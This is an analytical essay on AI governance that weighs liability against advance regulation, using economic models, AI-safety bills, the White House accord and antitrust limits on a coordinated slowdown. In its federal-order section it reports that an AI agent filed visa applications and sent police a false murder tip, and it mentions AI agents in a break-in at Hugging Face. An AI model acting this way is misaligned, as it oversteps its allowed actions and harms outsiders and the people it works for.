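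The people at Anthropic who make these judgements answer to a board. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects most of the directors, but Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. An outside reviewer like METR can disagree in public but cannot block the company's decisions. Anthropic writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough.

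On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic had told investors that it could lose customers through this kind of decision. The pause also goes further than Mowshowitz expected from the October filing, in which he saw no willingness to slow down alone.

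The pause is fairly good evidence that the company counts some harm to others, although a dangerous release could also have led to expensive lawsuits and badly damaged its reputation. The pause mainly protects people from misuse of the new models and from failures when customers use them. Pausing general release does not by itself stop a company from training models or using them internally, and Anthropic says in its safety policy that the near-term risk of sabotage lies mostly inside AI companies. In the race models, too, one lab slowing down alone reduces the danger much less than a limit on all labs.

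### What the staff have said

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied to a colleague who had resigned with a warning about extinction. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and estimated the chance at above 10 percent within the decade. The State of AI reported that he also said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent.

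With 8 billion people alive, a 10 percent chance of extinction means an expected 800 million deaths. By contrast, Anthropic argues in its August risk report that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe, undetected misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely.

Much of this difference comes from what each assessment covers. Hubinger estimated the danger from all developers' AI over ten years, including systems far more capable than today's, and he judged current models to be low-risk. The risk report covers the models one company had in summer 2026. A company could publish a reassuring report every few months, and every one could be correct except the last. Words like "very unlikely" are also hard to interpret when the harm is this large, because even a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone means 800,000 deaths on average.

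The prospectus is harder to reconcile with what Hubinger wrote. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) had raised the question of how the lawyers would phrase a risk factor that meant "we might cause the end of civilization". They settled on a reference to concerns raised within the organisation, from which an investor would not learn that the head of alignment science put the chance above one in ten. The State of AI had noted before the filing that Anthropic used to be able to talk about extinction with little consequence, whereas its officers and directors would have to sign the prospectus. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, so lawyers have good reason to prefer wording that nobody can prove wrong.

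The day before Anthropic went public, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a statement criticising the company's risk-taking. More than 1,000 people have now signed it. The share sale was still the largest ever. Perhaps most buyers thought the warnings exaggerated. But even a buyer who accepted Hubinger's estimate could have gone ahead, because if AI kills everyone, the buyer dies with or without the shares. As in Tan's race between two countries, the disaster doesn't affect the decision, which depends only on the profit to be made if the disaster doesn't happen.

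## When can liability replace rules set in advance?

In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI developers to slow down and asked the US government to help them coordinate. The Trump administration replied that each company could slow down by itself, and that liability for any harm it caused should be reason enough to do so. Liability can provide most of the incentive to prevent ordinary product errors. It is much less reliable for preventing a large cyberattack, and useless for preventing a catastrophe that would leave nobody to sue.

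### The administration's case

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the White House AI czar until March, argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

Scott Bessent mainly objects to giving AI companies what he calls a "liability shield". He says they warn of a 10 percent chance of extinction and then ask the government to relieve them of liability, which he calls "good business for them, bad business for the American people" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers*). He blames OpenAI's management, rather than its AI agents, for the break-in at Hugging Face, and says the labs "can slow down any time they want to".

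Sacks thinks that product liability and market pressure already discipline developers. He told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down, but to stop asking for an approval process that would supersede product liability, or for an antitrust waiver "so you can form a cartel" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He would still accept narrow standards for transparency and audits, provided the auditors were truly independent of the companies, according to a Chinese-language account of his Bloomberg interview (凤凰网, 2026, *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头*).

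His worry about approval has some basis in American law. Since *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), patients generally cannot sue under state law over the design of a medical device that received full federal approval. But approval doesn't have to replace liability. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court let a patient sue the maker of an approved drug over its warnings. Congress could choose either arrangement for AI.

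Bessent's example of extinction is awkward, because keeping developers liable for it would not make them any more careful to prevent it. His refusal to shield developers from liability matters for harms that leave survivors and a solvent company. Sacks may expect those to be the only harms worth planning for. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he calls the alarm about AI a "panic". Anyone who shares that view will see much less need for rules set in advance, so part of this dispute is about the size of the danger.

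### A federal order, and doubts about the law

In early October Anthropic revealed that one of its internal AI agents had tried to fill in US visa applications and had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Neither had much effect, but Anthropic told the authorities only months later, after finding the incidents in old logs. On October 9 a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to disclose incidents immediately and to remedy "any and all harm", and threatened unspecified consequences for delay. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) describes this as the closest the administration has come to mandating anything from the labs.

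The order also shows why liability needs some rules to support it. Victims cannot sue over a break-in they know nothing about, and a duty to disclose would require the developer to tell them. But a developer that expects only vague consequences may still find it cheaper to stay quiet.

Legal experts doubt that current law covers AI agents well. The main American hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to attribute to an agent acting on its own, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. Weil warned that an agent might do something that would count as a crime if a person did it, with nobody legally responsible. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland that it is still unsettled whether companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, and whether users share responsibility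 for the instructions they give.

Two proposals in Congress would fill some of these gaps. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue (Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*), and it would hold developers responsible even if they took reasonable care.

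The Hawley–Murphy standard resembles negligence, so a developer with sensible limits would owe nothing for harm from the remaining risk. Trahan's standard would make the developer pay for that harm too, which might lead it to release less. Kahn warns that strict liability might also curtail open-source AI and push developers into their customers' lines of business. Both effects are plausible. A developer that gives its model away earns nothing from users to cover their accidents, and one that is liable for its customers' services might prefer to run those services itself and keep the revenue.

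If victims need these bills before they can sue, relying on liability still requires passing new laws. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, supports liability but objects to people who treat it as an argument against regulation. He is right, because they would still have to show that liability is enough without regulation.

### Shavell's four tests

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, proposed four tests for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

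Liability works better when the company knows more than the government about which precautions are worth taking. It is also usually cheaper to run, because courts act only after an accident, while inspectors have to visit careful companies as well as careless ones. Regulation works better when a company could not pay in full for the harm it causes or might never be sued, because the company then considers only part of that harm when deciding how careful to be. Trout cites strong evidence from environmental accidents that companies unable to pay take less care.

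| Test | A chatbot misquotes a refund policy | An AI-assisted cyberattack cuts off banking | A catastrophe leaves no survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk? | The developer and deployer | The developer knows the model, and the government knows more about attackers | Nobody knows much, though the developer has the best evidence |
| Can the injurer pay? | Yes | Only in part | No |
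| Might it escape a suit? | Sometimes, when the loss is small | Often, when nobody traces the attack to a model | Certainly |
| Which costs less to run? | Liability | Possibly regulation, since there are few developers to inspect | Regulation, since no court could act |
| What should do most of the work? | Liability | Both | Rules set in advance |

Suppose 100,000 businesses run customer-service chatbots, and 200 disputes a year reach a tribunal at $5,000 each, for a total of $1 million. Inspecting every chatbot annually at $1,000 each would cost $100 million, and the inspectors would know less about each business's refund policy than the business does. Many people who lose small amounts will never bring a claim, but a consumer agency could pursue repeat offenders without approving every chatbot in advance.

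Cyberattacks are a harder case for liability. Kahn cites an Axios report that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have begun planning for the backlash if AI causes a disaster, though the report names no sources. It says they consider the most likely disaster to be a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet, power or water.

If such an attack did $300 billion of damage, and the developer whose model the attackers used had $131 billion, as Anthropic did in October, the developer could pay for 44 percent of the harm. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) points out that if an attacker uses AI to find a software flaw and write the code to exploit it, the victim may never learn what role AI played. If victims could prove the model's role half the time, the developer would expect to pay for about 22 percent of the harm.

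With both weaknesses, a precaution that costs $400 million and prevents $1 billion of expected harm would save the developer only about $218 million, so it would not pay for itself. With only one, the precaution would still be worthwhile. It would save the developer $437 million if the developer ran out of money but faced every suit, and $500 million if it escaped half the suits but could pay the rest. Weaknesses that are tolerable separately can therefore make liability ineffective when combined.

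No improvement in tort law would help with a catastrophe that left no survivors. Relying on liability usually saves money on inspectors, but here the benefit of inspection could far outweigh that saving. A government could spend $20 million a year inspecting each of five leading developers, or $100 million a year in total. If the inspections lowered the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by a tenth of a percentage point, that reduction would be worth $10 billion.

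The knowledge test provides the best argument for Sacks's caution, because regulators may not know which precautions prevent a catastrophe and could make developers spend money on useless ones. But developers' knowledge protects nobody if they have no reason to use it. A government can draw on some of that knowledge by requiring developers to disclose their tests, or by making them show that a model is safe enough instead of prescribing the precautions itself.

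*A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) finds that using liability and regulation together is generally better than using either alone. In the model, regulation falls short because the regulator has imperfect information, and liability falls short because injurers may escape suit or lack the money to pay. With both in place, a regulator can require the precautions it is sure about, and liability gives developers a reason to add the ones the regulator missed.

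### Why tests and liability need each other

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by the economists Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, applies this idea to AI systems whose effects on outsiders are uncertain before release. Developers in the model bear none of those effects unless they are liable for harm, and then they can pay only as much as they have. In the model, neither regulatory approval nor mandatory testing produces the best outcome by itself. When tests are cheap, combining mandatory tests with liability comes close to that outcome, even though developers cannot pay for all the harm.

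A variant of the testing example shows how this can happen. Suppose 1 model in 20 is certain to do $20 billion of harm and the rest are harmless. A test reveals which kind a developer has built. An untested model earns $700 million, while a tested one earns $300 million because testing delays its release. The developer has $5 billion.

| Policy | What the developer does | Average net benefit to society per model |
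|---|---|---|
| Neither | Skips the test and releases every model | −$300 million |
| Liability alone | Skips the test and releases every model | −$300 million |
| Mandatory test alone | Tests, then releases every model | −$700 million |
| Both | Tests, then withholds the dangerous models | $285 million |

Liability alone fails because the developer still expects to earn more by releasing an untested model. It faces a 5 percent chance of losing $5 billion, an expected loss of $250 million. Even after that loss, it expects to gain $450 million, compared with $285 million if it tests its models and holds back the dangerous ones. A mandatory test alone is worse than doing nothing, because it delays the developer, who then ignores the result.

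With both, a developer that finds that its model is dangerous knows it would lose $5 billion to earn $300 million, so it holds the model back. Its assets cover only a quarter of the harm, but the prospect of losing them is enough to deter release once the test shows that the harm, which had seemed unlikely, is certain.

Real tests are less decisive. If a test only changes the estimated chance of harm, this developer will release any model with less than a 6 percent chance, because 6 percent of $5 billion is the $300 million it would earn. Release is worthwhile for society only if the chance is below 1.5 percent. A regulator that could veto releases would have to deal with models between those two thresholds, and with models that could kill everyone, because liability adds nothing to the test for those.

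### How quickly should businesses adopt AI?

Testing assumes that somebody can discover the danger before release. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a technology whose dangers become clearer only with time. In the model, the best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, but firms bear only part of the damage, so they don't adopt it at the right pace on their own.

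This simplified version uses invented figures. There is a 20 percent chance that a new technology is dangerous. If it is, a disaster will reveal the danger at a rate of 30 percent a year. An industry that adopts the technology gains $1 billion a year but suffers a large one-off loss if the disaster happens while the technology is in use. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that the technology is dangerous, so the industry should adopt it once the expected yearly damage falls to $1 billion.

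| Share of the damage that firms bear | When they adopt, with $40 billion at stake | When they adopt, with $200 billion at stake |
|---|---|---|
| All | After 3.4 years | After 9 years |
| Half | After 9 months | After 6.6 years |
| 40 percent | Immediately | After 5.8 years |
| None | Immediately | Immediately |

The top row shows the best timing for society. When firms bear half the damage in the $40 billion industry, they wait less than a quarter as long as they should. Compensation paid afterwards would not undo the mistake, because the benefit of waiting is learning about the danger before the industry depends on the technology.

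Acemoglu and Lensman find that regulating every industry the same way helps but usually isn't enough. In the example, a tax of $500 million a year would correct the timing wherever firms bear half the damage. In a $40 billion industry whose firms already bear all the damage, perhaps because only their own customers suffer, the same tax would lengthen the wait from 3.4 to 5.8 years. A government therefore needs to know who bears the loss in each industry before it can set the right tax.

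They also find that faster technical progress can be a reason to adopt a technology more slowly, if the damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity. This conflicts with the common view that a country should hurry because AI is improving fast. Damage that grows with productivity is plausible for AI agents that control more money and machinery as they improve, but less so for a tool that drafts letters.

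### California moves from liability to disclosure

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from events such as a cyberattack. If a violation caused harm, the state's attorney general could have sought damages and a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, rising to 30 percent for later violations.

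The bill thus treated a disaster as a loss that falls on others, and was meant to make the developer take that loss into account. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the first penalty could have reached $100 million, plus damages. The bill also set rules for developers to follow in advance, so it was less purely a liability bill than its reputation suggests.

Its successor, SB 53, became law in September 2025. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both, called the earlier one "more of a liability-focused bill" and the new one "more focused on transparency". The new law requires large developers to report the risks of their technology and their safeguards against them. Schwarcz and Wolff note that it caps financial penalties at $1 million, even for incidents that kill more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.

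That limit is at most 0.1 percent of a $1 billion loss, so the penalty leaves almost all of the harm with the victims. They can still sue under ordinary tort law, since the limit applies to the state's penalties and not to private damages. But a $1 million fine is unlikely to persuade a developer to give up $400 million by testing for two more months.

Schwarcz and Wolff still think California was wise to move away from liability. More liability would bring in more insurers, whom they expect to do no better with AI than with hacking. Mandatory reports would help governments and insurers learn what goes wrong. Schwarcz and Wolff point to cybersecurity, where Congress left data collection to the private sector for two decades before passing a law in 2022 that would make many companies report incidents.

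The argument that liability depends on insurers understanding AI is less convincing for the richest developers. A company that can pay tens of billions in damages itself has a reason to prevent a $10 billion accident whether or not any insurer understands AI. The case for better information is stronger, but even a reporting law needs penalties large enough to make developers obey. If admitting an incident would cost a company $50 million in lost business, a $1 million fine gives it little reason to report the incident.

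### Anthropic's draft federal bill

In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. Under the draft, outside evaluators would assess AI models without needing a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic conceded that this wording was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

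Like SB 1047, the draft assumes that a catastrophe would hurt outsiders and that somebody should step in beforehand. But it would require the government to prove the danger, even though the developer holds most of the evidence. A model with a 1 percent chance of doing $1 trillion of harm carries an expected loss of $10 billion, yet a judge might reasonably decide that harm this unlikely is not imminent. If developers had to show that their models were safe enough, uncertainty would delay a release instead of permitting it.

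Sacks attacked the draft for covering too many companies. It classifies a model as frontier, and so subject to the rules, if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. He wrote that this would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). A fixed threshold does catch more companies as computing power gets cheaper, and many of their models may be harmless by the standards of the day. Yet liability works worst for small companies, because they are the least able to pay damages. If a start-up with a dangerous model is exempt from advance rules, the public has to rely on liability anyway. A threshold based on what a model can do would fit the danger better than one based on the size of the company or the training run.

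On November 30, Sellers (2026) reported in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model and was asking for mandatory checks on AI. Mandatory checks alone would not settle who pays if a model passes and then does harm. If passing protected the developer from lawsuits, victims would probably bear the loss, as they would under Ohio's bill on private verifiers.

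### The White House accord

The administration's main agreement with the industry deals with care and leaves speed alone. On September 29, 2026, the leaders of Google, Meta, Anthropic, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, describes its four recommendations:

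- Internal controls should track dangerous abilities and block AI-launched cyberattacks.
- A dedicated team should run those controls.
- An external auditor should check that they work.
- An independent committee of the board should oversee the team and review the auditor's reports.

The signatories of Trump's AI "constitution" declared that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies that signed already had several of the measures in place, and such controls can fail, as OpenAI's did before the break-in at Hugging Face.

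An outside auditor might well have spotted that weakness, so the accord could reduce some risks. But it sets no penalties and no limit on how fast companies develop AI. In Gan's model, the accord does not slow the race at all, because each lab still gains as much from speeding up. The accord would be reasonable if each company's carelessness harmed only itself, since a board committee could then protect the company from its own mistakes. But a board that answers to shareholders has less reason to protect rivals or the public.

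### Why a common pace needs coordination

Bessent and Sacks are right that no law stops a lab from slowing down. But in Gan's model, one lab slowing down alone reduces the danger far less than a limit on all three. Each lab therefore needs some assurance that the others will slow down too, but an agreement between them may be illegal.

The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Competitors who agree to delay better products risk breaking it, and anyone who pays more as a result can sue for three times the loss. Acting for the sake of safety may not protect them. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument, holding that a defendant cannot justify restraining competition by claiming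 that competition is dangerous. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would make a similar claim.

Each lab can lawfully announce its own limits and watch what the others do, as long as they have not agreed on a pace. Labs can also generally work together on technical safety standards, and the accord provides for regular meetings about those. They can jointly lobby for a law that would slow them all down, because the Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying since a 1961 railroad case.

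Amodei asked for a narrow waiver so that the companies could hold the safety talks that a coordinated slowdown requires. Altman and Musk supported the idea. Critics see self-interest in it. Zephyr Teachout complains in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026) that the companies' proposals, which include immunity from collusion law and federal preemption of state laws, all "untether AI regulation from the law". A badly drafted waiver could hurt customers, because three labs that agreed to postpone their next models could keep charging for the current ones without fear that a rival would offer something better.

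The benefit of a waiver depends on who bears the loss. If the labs share it, as in Gan's model, they would need only permission to agree and a way to enforce the agreement. If outsiders bear it, the labs have no reason to choose a slow pace and might use the waiver to protect their profits.

A government limit on the pace of development would avoid both problems. Companies that obey a federal limit are not conspiring with one another, and officials could base the limit on the public's losses as well as the companies'. Officials would still need good information about the danger, and an American limit would not bind a developer in China. Sacks opposes slowing the whole industry. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering giving the accord legal force. That would make the accord's audits compulsory, but it would not slow anyone down unless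 the government also limited the pace of development.
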